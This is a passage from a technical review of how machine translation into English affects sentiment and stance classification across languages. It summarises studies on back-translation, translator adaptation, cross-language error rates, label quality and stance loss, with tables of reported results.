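Some errors can't be attributed to either translation step alone, so it isn't meaningful to divide them in half. For example, when EuroLLM translated "Sad RIP" into Polish and back, the result was "Garden RIP", presumably because "Sad" was left unchanged in the Polish and then mistranslated on the way back into English.

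The 2020 study by Artetxe and colleagues allows a rough check on the halving of distribution shift. People translated XNLI's sentence pairs from English into Spanish, and a machine translated them back into English. Training RoBERTa on back-translated English raised its accuracy on these pairs by 2.8 points, from 84.6% to 87.4%. The researchers also collected new pairs from native Spanish speakers, which needed only one translation, into English. On those pairs, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, from 79.0% to 80.5%.

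Half of 2.8 is 1.4, so the assumption does well here. But the check covers only one language, the two sets of pairs differ in content and machine translator, and repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points. The check also doesn't apply to information loss, where the assumption is less reliable.

### How much it matters depends on the task

In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues used NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, to translate the test texts for six tasks into English, then classified them with RoBERTa. They trained RoBERTa either on original English alone or on original English plus back-translated copies, and averaged accuracy over languages and five runs.

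| Dataset and task | Original English only | With back-translated English | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 79.9% | 85.2% | +5.3 |
| PAWS-X: do two sentences mean the same? | 87.3% | 89.9% | +2.6 |
| XStoryCloze: which ending fits the story? | 89.3% | 91.2% | +1.9 |
| XCOPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 72.9% | 74.3% | +1.4 |
| MARC: how many stars did the reviewer give? | 57.6% | 58.8% | +1.2 |
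| EXAMS: which exam answer is right? | 36.3% | 36.2% | −0.1 |

Inference gained over four times as much as review rating, which is the closest of the six to sentiment analysis. One likely reason is that inference depends on comparing the words of two texts, and translation can easily change words that matched. A review is a single text, and "terrible" is still a strong clue when the rest of the sentence sounds slightly foreign.

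XNLI's construction also inflates the contrast. Its non-English pairs are human translations from English, so the machine-translated version has been translated twice, while the MARC reviews were translated only once. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) also documents errors in XNLI's human translations. People write real posts in their own language, so the 1.2 points on reviews and the 1.5 points on the new Spanish pairs are better guides for such posts than the 5.3 points.

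Artetxe and colleagues also applied their formulas to English test data for the same kinds of task, with 15 languages as the intermediate step. Most of the damage from translation came from lost information. Distribution shift caused a smaller but noticeable part, which was largest for inference. Overall damage was greater for languages unlike English and for low-resource languages such as Oromo and Uyghur. They trained each classifier only once for these estimates, so small differences between languages mean little.

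Even with the researchers' best remedies and a stronger English model, DeBERTa, the translated route reached 59.2% on reviews, 1.6 points below the best multilingual model reading the original languages (60.8%). On XCOPA, the translated route scored 12 points higher because it could use an English model with better general knowledge. Rating a review needs less of that knowledge, so the English model's advantage offsets less of the noise that translation adds. Consistent with this, *MASIVE* found that machine-translating the test texts made models worse at identifying feelings, though the result does not show how much of the decline came from lost information and how much from unfamiliar wording.

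### Training the classifier on translated text

Training on back-translated English is the most direct remedy, and it may also make accuracy more equal between languages. In the 2020 study, RoBERTa trained on original English scored 91.2% on English pairs and 66.8% on pairs translated from Urdu, a gap of 24.4 points. After training on English translated into Finnish and back, it scored 91.4% and 73.6%, a gap of 17.8 points. Finnish is not among XNLI's languages, so the classifier had apparently learned to handle translated English in general, and a team might not need to repeat the process for every language.

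Much of the gain from back-translated training came from correcting the excess of "neutral" labels. When Artetxe and colleagues left the training alone and adjusted the classifier until it gave each label as often as it should, average accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.6%, compared with 82.3% for back-translated training. The adjustment is easy to make, but it requires the true share of each label in each language. The ministry is trying to measure that share, so it would have to estimate it from posts labelled by hand.

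Training on back-translated text can make a classifier worse at some kinds of reasoning. On English tests designed to probe specific weaknesses, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap from 64.9% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on pairs that depend on opposites from 72.9% to 56.6%. RoBERTa also got worse at reasoning about numbers. A classifier that is less accurate on opposites could be a poor choice for sentiment analysis. The 2020 study replaced the original examples with back-translated ones. Later studies kept both, which may reduce the problem.

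Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, tried the mixed version on low-resource languages. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on natural language inference in Aymara, Guarani and Quechua from 53.1% to 62.4% with NLLB as the translator. F1 for sentiment in languages of Indonesia rose only from 79.4 to 81.2. The mixed version made no difference in finding names of people and places in African languages.

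They also replaced NLLB with Google Translate, which alone raised the inference score from 53.1% to 63.6%. Training on back-translated text raised it further, to 69.9%, so retraining still helped with a better translator, at least in 2023. Ebing and Glavaš point out that the inference and sentiment tests are translations from other languages, and the same caution applies to these tests as to XNLI.

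Recent pipelines do not always use the remedy of training classifiers on translated text. None of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect*, Meta's 2025 study of toxic posts, was trained on it. Teams that rely on a ready-made tool often can't retrain it, and a word list such as VADER has no training step.

Large language models that label posts from a written instruction have no task-specific training set to back-translate, so the two formulas cannot separate their errors. A team can still measure the total loss of accuracy by comparing the models' results on original and back-translated English. Such models may also respond to the style of translation itself. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) tests for this in 30 languages by asking a model to choose between a human-written answer and a back-translated version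 of it.

### Adapting the translator

A team can make the translations more like the classifier's training data instead of preparing the classifier for translated English. Artetxe and colleagues (2023) translated the English training examples into the other languages, then trained the translation model NLLB to turn those translations back into the original English. A translation model adapted this way on English tweets would produce English that looks more like tweets.

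Adapting NLLB sentence by sentence raised inference accuracy only from 79.9% to 80.8% and review accuracy from 57.6% to 58.2%. When the researchers also had it translate all the parts of an example together, inference accuracy reached 83.8%, but review accuracy reached only 58.3%. Translating the parts together makes it easier to use the same word for the same thing, which would have avoided the mismatch between "operatives" and "agents". The equivalent for social media would be to translate a reply together with the post it answers.

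Combining the adapted translator with training on back-translated text gave 85.9% on inference and 59.1% on reviews, barely more than training on back-translated text alone, which makes sense if both methods fix the same mismatch.

Choosing a better translator can matter as much. On XNLI, replacing the translations supplied with the dataset with NLLB's raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the test texts were translated. When the researchers instead translated the training data into each language and trained a multilingual model on it, the same change raised accuracy by 0.2 points. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables and argument support the order given here.) The pipeline is sensitive to translation quality because every post it labels has been translated.

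Another approach targets translationese directly. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) trains a model to translate into Dutch, rewarding it when detectors like the one Valentini and colleagues built classify its output as original Dutch. This requires no labelled posts, but text that reads like an original Dutch book may still differ from the tweets a classifier was trained on.

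### Optimising the translator for the classifier

A more radical option is to reward the translator when the classifier gets the label right, rather than when people would approve of the translation. *Machine Translation for Machines* (Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2019) did this with German and Italian tweets. The translator randomly generated five English versions of each of 583 labelled tweets. It then learned from the version for which an English sentiment classifier gave the correct label the highest probability.

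On 2,173 other tweets, the method raised F1 from 83.2 to 84.4 for German and from 81.6 to 84.5 for Italian. F1 on human-made English versions of the same tweets was 85.1, so the method recovered most of the loss from ordinary translation.

The translator no longer conveyed what the tweets said. It turned positive tweets into "I'm happy" or "It's good!" and negative ones into "I'm sorry" or "it is not good!", and its BLEU score fell close to zero. The translator was now classifying the sentiment itself, and the English classifier only had to recognise a stock phrase. As a result, nobody could check a label by reading the translation, or reuse the text to study stance or topics. If the translator misread a dialect, its output would still be fluent and sound certain.

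*Modelling Latent Translations for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) uses a similar reward, based on the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Artetxe and colleagues later reported a score 3.9 points higher on XNLI with the simpler remedies, although they also had newer models.

T3L, the system behind the "operatives" example, trains the translator and the classifier together without a reward. Normally a translator commits to one word at a time, and training cannot trace a wrong label back through that choice. T3L passes on a "soft" translation instead. If the translator gives "agents" a probability of 0.6 and "operatives" 0.4, the classifier receives a blend of the lists of numbers that represent the two words:

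0.6 × agents + 0.4 × operatives

Every step is now ordinary arithmetic, so training can adjust the translation model and the classifier together when the predicted label is wrong. After training on 100 labelled Spanish examples, T3L favoured "agents" in both sentences and the classifier gave the right answer. In a Swahili inference test, accuracy was 62.1% with soft translations and 57.7% when Unanue and colleagues passed only the most likely words to the classifier.

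Across all of XNLI's languages, the 100 examples raised average accuracy only slightly, from 67.4% to 68.6%. They raised it much more, from 75.8% to 82.5%, when the task was sorting news articles by subject. However, an ordinary multilingual model given the same 100 examples reached 81.7% on that task, so most of the improvement came from having labelled examples in the right language. T3L also took about eight times as long as the multilingual model on XNLI and twelve times as long on news. It works only if the translator and the classifier share a vocabulary, so a team cannot attach it to an off-the-shelf sentiment tool.

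## How sentiment errors differ from language to language

Differential error is error whose rate or direction differs between the groups being compared, which here are languages. Several studies have tested the pipeline in more than one language, with conflicting conclusions. Translation into English raised accuracy for tweets in one study and lowered it for customer feedback in another, while a third study found no consistent effect. Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons.

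### Why accuracy can rise after translation

In 2023, Chew and colleagues ran the broadest test on tweets, using 30,000 in each of 13 European languages and 10,000 each in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. They translated the tweets into English and back with Google Translate. They then scored the original, English and back-translated versions with Polyglot, which has a separate list of positive and negative words for each language and checks which kind a tweet contains more of. The journal version, *Evaluating Machine Translation Solutions for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (Chew, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), used 20,000 tweets for each European language and 9,000 for each of the other three.

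| Version of the tweets | Word list | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Source language | 65.17% | 65.36% |
| English translation | English | 70.12% | 70.14% |
| Back-translation | Source language | 64.76% | 64.03% |

(The researchers call these figures medians, but they are medians over 1,000 random resamplings of the tweets, not over the languages.)

The gain of about five points in English surprised the researchers. The word list changed along with the text, so the gain does not show that translation preserved the sentiment. Polyglot's English list is longer than its other lists and covers more of the words in a tweet. Suppose the English list would score 78% on perfect translations, and Google Translate's errors lowered the score by 8 points. The result would be 70%, still above the 65% on the originals. A perfect translator combined with a weaker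 English list would also give 70%, and this experiment does not distinguish between the two cases.

Sentiment scores can differ sharply between English and other languages even when no text is translated. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), one classifier scored 36.48% of language models' English answers as negative, but only 0.68% of their answers in seven other languages. The study could not separate uneven behaviour by the classifier from possible real differences in the tone or length of the English answers.

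Chew and colleagues list which languages gained and lost accuracy compared with the original tweets.

| Language | In English, 2023 | In English, 2025 | Back-translated, 2023 | Back-translated, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albanian | rose | rose | fell | fell |
| Arabic | not listed | rose | fell | fell |
| Bosnian | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| Bulgarian | rose | rose | rose | fell |
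| Chinese | not listed | rose | fell | fell |
| Croatian | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| German | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| Hindi | not listed | rose | rose | rose |
| Hungarian | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| Polish | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| Portuguese | fell | rose | rose | rose |
| Russian | fell | fell | rose | rose |
| Slovak | rose | rose | fell | rose |
| Slovenian | fell | fell | rose | fell |
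| Spanish | rose | rose | fell | fell |
| Swedish | fell | fell | rose | rose |

The results for Portuguese, Bulgarian, Slovak and Slovenian each switched between gain and loss across the two versions, so some of these differences are probably small. The papers' 99% intervals, about ±0.01 points around each overall figure, are too narrow for the data. Ordinary sampling error is about ±0.2 points on 420,000 tweets and about ±0.7 points on 30,000 tweets in a single language.

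The test also excluded neutral tweets, apparently those that Polyglot itself labelled neutral. If so, it excluded any translation that had lost all its sentiment words instead of counting it as an error. This is a serious omission because the main effect of machine translation in the Arabic study was to make positive or negative text neutral.

Back-translation can hide translation errors, although it seems a fairer test because it uses the same word list before and after. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in 2023 and 1.3 in 2025. In 2023 it rose in 11 of the 16 languages, even though a round trip through English cannot add meaning. The researchers suggest that unusual words came back as common ones that were on Polyglot's lists. Such gains would hide losses elsewhere. Some errors are also reversed on the way back. The "x" in the Malay post could pass into English as "x like it" and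 return as *x suka*, so the round trip would show no error even though the English version had lost the "not".

### When translation lowers accuracy

Poncelas, Lohar and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification*, got the opposite result with trained classifiers instead of word lists. Their data were short customer feedback on hotels, restaurants and software, sorted into categories by hand. The researchers counted plain comments as positive, and complaints, requests and bug reports as negative. They built their own translation systems and trained a classifier of the same design in each language, on 1,527 to 3,066 sentences.

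| Source language | BLEU score of the translator into English | Accuracy on originals | In English | Back in the source language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 32.1 | 78.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Spanish | 40.5 | 85.6% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Japanese | 12.9 | 81.6% | 65.9% | 72.6% |

In the Spanish row, accuracy was five points lower in English but only 0.4 points lower after translation back into Spanish, so a round-trip test can hide much of the loss in English. Some errors remained even after the round trip. One customer wrote *seguro volveré*, "I will come back for sure". Because *seguro* also means "insurance", the translator produced "I will return insurance", and the mistake was still there in the Spanish back-translation.

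Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the English classifier rather than the translation. It was right about only 72.8% of feedback originally in English, less than the other three classifiers managed in their own languages. But a second experiment suggests that translation also lowered accuracy. The researchers translated the 500 English test sentences into the other languages and used those languages' classifiers. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.3% in French, 67.3% in Spanish and 57.3% in Japanese, although each of these classifiers had done better than the English one on text originally in its own language. Since 54% of the sentences were positive, the Japanese result is barely better than labelling everything positive.

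Together with the results for tweets, this suggests that whether translation helps depends heavily on the quality of the source-language tool it is compared with. Translation scored five points higher than short word lists but three to 16 points lower than trained classifiers.

Poncelas and colleagues also tested indirect translation, using English as the intermediate language. Indirect translation is common where no good direct translator exists. Breton, for example, is often translated through French.

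| Source language | In English | On into French | On into Spanish | On into Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 75.4% | (77.9%) | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Spanish | 80.5% | 81.3% | (85.2%) | 67.2% |
| Japanese | 65.9% | 66.7% | 69.7% | (72.6%) |

(The figures in brackets are the back-translations from the previous table.)

In three cases, text that was translated from English into a third language scored higher than it had in English. The second translation could not recover meaning that the first had lost, so the improvement must come from the classifiers, from more regular wording or from chance. For Spanish feedback translated through English into French, the improvement amounts to two or three sentences out of 300. In the researchers' example of more regular wording, the French *sympa* ("nice") came back from English as *agréable*, which is 13 times as common in their translation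 data. These results are weak evidence about Breton posts that reach an English classifier through French, because English was never the final language of a two-step translation.

### Looking for a shift instead of counting errors

If translation flips the sentiment of equal numbers of positive and negative posts, accuracy falls but the share of negative posts stays the same. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, therefore looked for changes in the overall distribution of sentiment. They used TED talk transcripts and Global Voices news articles, both of which exist in several languages, and covered German, English, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese.

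For each language, the researchers ran one sentiment tool over three versions of the same text in that language. When English was paired with German, for example, the English versions were the existing English text, a machine translation of its German counterpart, and the English text machine-translated into German and back. This avoids comparing a good tool with a bad one. However, the researchers had no human labels, so they could tell that translation changed the scores, but not which scores were right.

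Hartung and colleagues tested three translators: NLLB, Argos Translate and BERT2BERT. Most of the translations changed the sentiment distribution by a statistically significant amount, but the direction usually varied between the talks and the news, and between direct translation and back-translation. They concluded that they could not confirm a bias. The only pattern that held in both collections was a shift towards neutral with Argos, which they say occurred in translation from German to English. Judging by the paper's notation, however, the texts behind this result seem to have been in German and scored by a German tool, so it is poor evidence about German posts in an English pipeline.

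Statistical significance is a bad guide to the size of a shift here because it depends so much on the number of texts. If translation raised the share of negative lines from 30% to 30.5%, the difference would almost certainly be significant in a standard test with 300,000 lines, as in several of the TED comparisons, but would have almost no chance of being significant with the 475 German and Hebrew lines from Global Voices. The researchers also measured the distance between the distributions of scores, which was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every case, but this measure has no agreed threshold for bias.

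The lack of a consistent direction also offers limited reassurance, because the transport ministry would use one translator on one kind of text. That combination could make Malay speakers look calmer, even if another translator made them look angrier. Edited news and prepared talks contain little of the slang and shorthand that cause trouble in posts, and many of the "original" transcripts were themselves translations by volunteers.

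### The same English tools on 14 languages

Araújo, Pereira and Benevenuto (2020), in *A comparative study of machine translation for multilingual sentence-level sentiment analysis*, tested the same English tools on texts from different languages. They gathered 14 sets of texts that people had labelled positive or negative, one of them in English, and translated the other 13 into English with Google, Microsoft and Yandex. Each tool's final label for a translated text was the majority vote over the three translations. The paper refers to 13 English tools, although its detailed tables list 15.

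The researchers computed each tool's F1 without the texts it labelled neutral, and separately reported the share of texts it labelled positive or negative. The table gives the average F1 over all the English tools and the results for SentiStrength, one of the two tools they recommend.

| Language | Kind of text | Average F1 | SentiStrength F1 | Share SentiStrength labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
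| English (not translated) | Tweets | 0.78 | 0.85 | 75% |
| Spanish | Tweets | 0.77 | 0.87 | 77% |
| French | Tweets | 0.77 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Russian | Tweets | 0.76 | 0.84 | 81% |
| Croatian | Food reviews | 0.75 | 0.83 | 91% |
| German | Tweets | 0.74 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Greek | Tweets | 0.73 | 0.82 | 79% |
| Dutch | Tweets | 0.73 | 0.90 | 78% |
| Portuguese | Tweets | 0.72 | 0.78 | 75% |
| Chinese | Product reviews | 0.70 | 0.82 | 79% |
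| Italian | Product reviews | 0.70 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Hindi | Product reviews | 0.66 | 0.77 | 58% |
| Czech | Film reviews | 0.62 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Haitian Creole | Tweets | 0.57 | 0.47 | 62% |

The texts differ between languages, which makes it hard to tell how much harm translation does. Araújo and colleagues observe that, apart from Haitian Creole, English would be hard to pick out from a chart of the results, and they take this as a sign that translation does little harm. But because the texts differ, the scores for English tweets are not a fair upper limit for the other languages. SO-CAL, the other tool they recommend, scored 0.92 on translated Chinese product reviews and 0.85 on untranslated English tweets, probably because the reviews were easier. Czech may have done badly because film reviews are hard or because Czech translated poorly, and we can't tell which from the data.

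The paper is unclear even about what kinds of text it analyses. It lists the Russian texts as tweets in one place and as product reviews from blogs in another. It lists the Italian texts as product reviews but takes them from a study of tweets. The researchers name differences in source and labelling as the biggest limitation of their work.

The averages have a further problem. One of the tools recognises only emoticons, and it scored zero in Chinese, Hindi and Dutch because it labelled none of the texts. Without that tool, the Chinese average rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the Hindi one from 0.66 to 0.70 and the Dutch one from 0.73 to about 0.79, which is higher than English. (The Dutch set contains only 120 tweets.)

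Leaving out neutral answers inflates the scores for some languages more than others. VADER's F1 was almost the same on Hindi (0.87) and English (0.89), but it labelled only 35% of the Hindi reviews positive or negative, compared with 52% of the English tweets. Human annotators had labelled every one of these texts positive or negative, so each "neutral" was a mistake. In the ministry's table, those mistakes would make Hindi speakers look less emotional.

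The size of the gap between languages also depends on the tool, so a single error rate for translated Haitian Creole would mean little without the name of the classifier. SentiStrength's F1 fell from 0.85 for English to 0.47 for Haitian Creole. The F1 of a paid Google tool fell only from 0.81 to 0.73, and the tool labelled 99% of the Haitian tweets.

The choice of translator mattered much less. Average F1 was 0.73 with Google and Yandex, 0.72 with Microsoft and 0.70 with a crude translator that replaced each word separately. Most of the English tools rely heavily on word lists, so muddled grammar affects them little, but the result may not apply to classifiers that analyse whole sentences. Translators that give similar results can also share an error, such as choosing the wrong sense of a dialect word.

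Araújo and colleagues also ran three tools made for languages other than English on the original texts. On average, these tools did better than the English ones in Chinese, Dutch, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and worse in French, Greek and Italian. Some of these averages are unreliable. The French one is low largely because one commercial tool labelled none of the positive tweets correctly, and the Russian one comes from a tool that labelled only 8% of the texts. The researchers based their conclusion that translation can match or beat native tools on the best English tools, not on the average.

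### Agreement with GDELT is not accuracy

GDELT is a database that automatically scores the tone of news from around the world, after translating non-English articles into English. An article's tone is the percentage of its words that are positive minus the percentage that are negative, so a 400-word article with 8 positive and 20 negative words has a tone of 2 − 5 = −3.

GDELT's software is not public. For *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, Klimin (2026) wrote an imitation of it and compared the imitation's scores with those in GDELT's archive. Klimin made new English translations of articles not in English, using M2M100, a small open model. No person judged the tone of any article, so the comparison is between two automatic scores, and for articles not in English, both depend on machine translation.

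| Language | Articles | Average difference in tone | CCC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (not translated) | 193,550 | 1.79 | 0.749 (0.736–0.759) |
| Spanish | 500 | 2.10 | 0.630 (0.569–0.681) |
| Russian | 500 | 2.56 | 0.593 (0.524–0.657) |
| French | 500 | 2.40 | 0.515 (0.443–0.581) |
| Chinese | 499 | 2.64 | 0.513 (0.402–0.620) |
| German | 500 | 2.61 | 0.446 (0.332–0.543) |

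CCC, the concordance correlation coefficient, measures how closely pairs of scores match. If x is the archived score and y the imitation's, then

CCC = 2 × Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

It is 1 only if both routes give every article the same score, and 0 if the scores are unrelated.

The German figure of 45% measures agreement between GDELT's translator and M2M100, not accuracy. A mistake that both translators make counts as agreement, and a sentence that M2M100 gets right but GDELT's translator gets wrong lowers the score. The figure therefore does not mean that GDELT is 45% accurate on German news, or that it misreads German more often than Spanish.

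Klimin also downloaded the articles months or years after GDELT had processed them, so publishers may have changed the text. Among English articles whose title and length matched GDELT's record, agreement (CCC) rose from 0.749 to 0.830, though matching by length guarantees part of that improvement. The English and non-English samples also had different selection rules. Klimin says that the lower agreement cannot be attributed to any one of these causes.

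CCC also depends on how much the articles vary. Russian had a larger average difference than French (2.56 against 2.40) but a higher CCC, which can happen when the Russian articles cover a wider range of tones. The table shows that reprocessing the same news with a different translator would noticeably change the scores for individual articles, more so for German than for Spanish.

### Labels of unequal quality

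Human labels would make an accuracy test possible, but their quality varies by language too. The European labels in the study by Chew and colleagues come from *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), for which 83 native speakers labelled over 1.6 million tweets. Some tweets went to two people, so the researchers could measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

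| Language | Agreement between labellers |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.61 |
| Polish | 0.57 |
| Slovenian | 0.49 |
| Bulgarian | 0.37 |
| German | 0.34 |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian (together) | 0.3–0.4 |
| Albanian, Spanish | below 0.2 |
| Hungarian, Portuguese, Russian, Slovak, Swedish | unknown (one labeller each) |

Mozetič and colleagues call the labelling of over 250,000 Spanish tweets largely a waste of effort. Classifiers they trained on the Spanish and Albanian labels did barely better than chance. The rise or fall of Spanish accuracy in the study by Chew and colleagues is therefore weak evidence.

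A little arithmetic shows how much poor labels can distort a comparison. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right about a share *a* of the posts, a share *e* of the human labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. A test will then report

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A classifier's measured accuracy includes posts where it made the same mistake as the labeller. If the classifier is right 85% of the time in each of two languages, but 5% of the labels are wrong in one and 25% in the other, its measured accuracy will be 81.5% and 67.5%. The 14-point gap comes from the labels, not from translation. Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between two methods, which equals the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e), where e is the share of labels that are wrong. With 25% of labels wrong, a true gain or loss of ten points would look like five.

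*Large language models identify immigration attitudes in online discourse regardless of language* describes a set of tweets with two labellers per language. For Arabic, Hungarian, Indonesian and Korean, one of the two worked from Google Translate because native speakers were hard to recruit. As with the hydrogen tweets, a pipeline could get credit for some of its translation errors if the labels contain the same ones, but here only in those four languages. The researchers settled disagreements between labellers themselves, which would catch some of these errors but not those both labellers made.

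Chew and colleagues had no human labels for the Arabic, Chinese and Hindi tweets. Algorithms trained in each language had labelled them, so "accuracy" for these three languages means agreement between two programs, much as in the GDELT comparison.

### What predicts a language's error

The amount of text available to train the translator is probably the best single predictor of the size of the loss. Haitian Creole came last in the 14-language test, and Araújo and colleagues suggest this was because of a lack of bilingual text. In the customer feedback test, losses were larger where the translator had less training data: 3.4 points for French (51 million sentence pairs), 5.1 for Spanish (39 million) and 15.7 for Japanese (8.7 million). The translators' BLEU scores predicted the order less well, because Spanish had the highest score but lost more than French. Three languages are too few to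 be sure, though, and Japanese is also the least like English.

Distance from English is hard to separate from a shortage of bilingual text, since many distant languages have less of it. Artetxe and colleagues found that back-translation did more damage in languages unlike English. But distance alone is a poor predictor of sentiment errors. German is closely related to English, yet it had the lowest agreement in the GDELT comparison, below Chinese and Russian. Translation into English made sentiment analysis more accurate for tweets in Hungarian, which belongs to a different language family, and less accurate for tweets in Swedish, another close relative of English.

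A fair test of distance would send the same text through each language, as Wiśniewski and Czudy did with their Reddit comments. When they changed the instruction to the model, the wording of their translations changed most in Polish, the only Slavic language of the five. However, a change in wording is not necessarily an error, and their main scores are averages over all five languages.

Script seems to matter mainly through software support. Chew and colleagues say they ruled out script, language family and geography as explanations for their differences. Russian and Bulgarian both use Cyrillic, yet accuracy in English fell for one and rose for the other. Serbian, however, dropped out of the study because of its script.

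Chinese stood out in another part of that study, in which the researchers represented each tweet as a list of numbers and measured its distance from its back-translation. The average distance in Chinese was 0.184, over three times the distance from a typical tweet to its nearest neighbour in the sample (0.057). In most of the other languages, the back-translation was closer to the original than any other tweet was. Back-translation also shortened Chinese tweets by about 40%, compared with 20–25% for the other languages. But the Chinese tweets were all about COVID-19, so their neighbours were unusually close, and they contained more English words than the other tweets. These differences make it hard to attribute the results to the script.

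The Arabic study suggests that dialect could matter as much as language, but none of these evaluations reports results by dialect. A row for "Arabic" may average a good result for standard Arabic with a poor one for Levantine, and the ministry's row for "Malay" could hide similar differences.

An English-language pipeline does not always make the fewest errors on text originally written in English. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tested a classifier that detects values such as security or tradition in English sentences. Its average F1 was 0.320 on machine-translated sentences and 0.254 on those originally in English. The training data may explain the gap. Only 14% of the sentences in the dataset were originally English, so if the training sentences had the same mix, the classifier learned mostly from translated text and had few examples of native English. The subjects of the English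 sentences may also have been harder to classify.

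## What translation does to stance

Translation can preserve a post's sentiment but lose its stance. An invented Malay comment under a news story about the transport minister reads *Akhirnya letak jawatan juga! Berita terbaik tahun ni*, "Resigned at last! Best news this year." The sentiment is positive, but the stance towards the minister is against, because the writer is happy to see the minister go. Malay, like Chinese, often omits the subject, so the translator has to supply one in English. If the translation is "I finally resigned! Best news this year", a sentiment classifier will still label it correctly, but a stance classifier can no longer identify the minister as the target.

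Even with a perfect translation, a ministry that treated positive posts as support would count this comment in the minister's favour. Negative wording can also express support. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a tweet that supports the statement "climate change is the real concern" by calling climate change the biggest "terror threat" in the world.

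### What the translation has to preserve

A stance classifier needs to recognise the target in the translated text, but names are easily mistranslated. For example, the name of the Spanish political party Podemos means "we can". Given the invented post *podemos ya no engaña a nadie* ("Podemos no longer fools anyone"), a translator that misses the name might return "we can no longer fool anyone", which loses the criticism of the party.

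The classifier also has to attribute each opinion to the right person. German can mark whose opinion it is with the form of the verb. In an invented example, someone posts *Der Minister war im Fernsehen. Windräder seien schuld an den Strompreisen.* The form *seien*, instead of *sind*, marks the second sentence as a report of what the minister said. In English this could become "The minister was on TV. Wind turbines are to blame for electricity prices," which makes the writer seem to oppose wind power.

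Negation can be ambiguous even when the vocabulary is familiar. Informal French usually drops the *ne* from *ne ... plus* ("no longer"), so the invented post *on veut plus de taxe carbone* can mean either "we want more carbon tax" or "we don't want a carbon tax any more". A French reader could usually tell which from the rest of the conversation. A machine translator given only the post lacks that context, and if it picks the wrong meaning, it reverses the stance.

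Irony often depends on a small word. In another invented German post, *Na toll, das Tempolimit kommt*, the *na* makes it fairly clear that the writer is annoyed about a new speed limit. The English translation "Great, the speed limit is coming" omits the *na* and sounds like support.

Slogans can lose their political meaning in a word-for-word translation. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (Milano, Plum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Luxembourg. Some French-speaking service staff say *En français, s'il vous plaît* ("In French, please") when customers address them in Luxembourgish. Luxembourgish speakers quote the phrase as a sign that the staff are unwilling to integrate. The English translation is a polite request and does not show that the original was in French.

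Translating a hashtag can also hide the stance it expresses. Suppose Malaysians protest against higher bus fares by walking to work, under the invented hashtag *#jalankaki* ("on foot"). The post *hari ni #jalankaki lagi* would become "today #walking again", which looks like a post about exercise. Many teams delete hashtags before translation anyway.

Better translators should avoid some of these errors, but the hashtag would still cause errors because its translation is already accurate. To classify it correctly, the classifier would need information about the protest.

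### Propaganda in search results

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a task close to stance detection on both translated and original text. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, including English, for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. They turned each narrative into a yes/no question, such as whether sanctions on Russia mainly hurt the EU. Human coders decided whether each page supported the narrative.

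GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, translated the pages into English, and the researchers ran seven classifiers on both the original pages and the translations. The scores below are F1 scores for the label "supports the narrative".

| Classifier | English translation | Original text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.60 |
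| SetFit | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| XLM-R | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Switching to the original text changed F1 by at most 0.02, in either direction. (The bottom three classifiers learned from the coders' labels, while the others worked from a written instruction.)

The researchers also asked native or fluent speakers to check whether 78 of the translations, about ten per language, preserved the main claims and the stance. The speakers rated 67 (86%) as adequate and 11 (14%) as having minor losses, and found none that materially distorted the meaning. German had the fewest adequate translations, with six of ten, followed by Polish with seven of ten. All the Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian translations were rated adequate.

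These results are reassuring, but the samples are small. If the 78 pages were a random sample, the true rate of serious distortion could still be as high as about 4%, even though none was found. For a single language with ten pages, it could be as high as about 26%. Only one person rated each translation.

The F1 comparison also favours translation slightly, because the coders labelled the English version. As with the hydrogen tweets, a classifier's label could count as correct even though it reflected a translation error, but the speakers' ratings suggest this was rare.

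The 0.02 figure pools all nine languages, which is a more serious limitation for comparing them. Translation could lower accuracy in Polish and raise it in Arabic with little effect on the pooled figure. Tonneau and colleagues argue that translation does not explain the differences they found between languages, but the pooled scores cannot rule it out.

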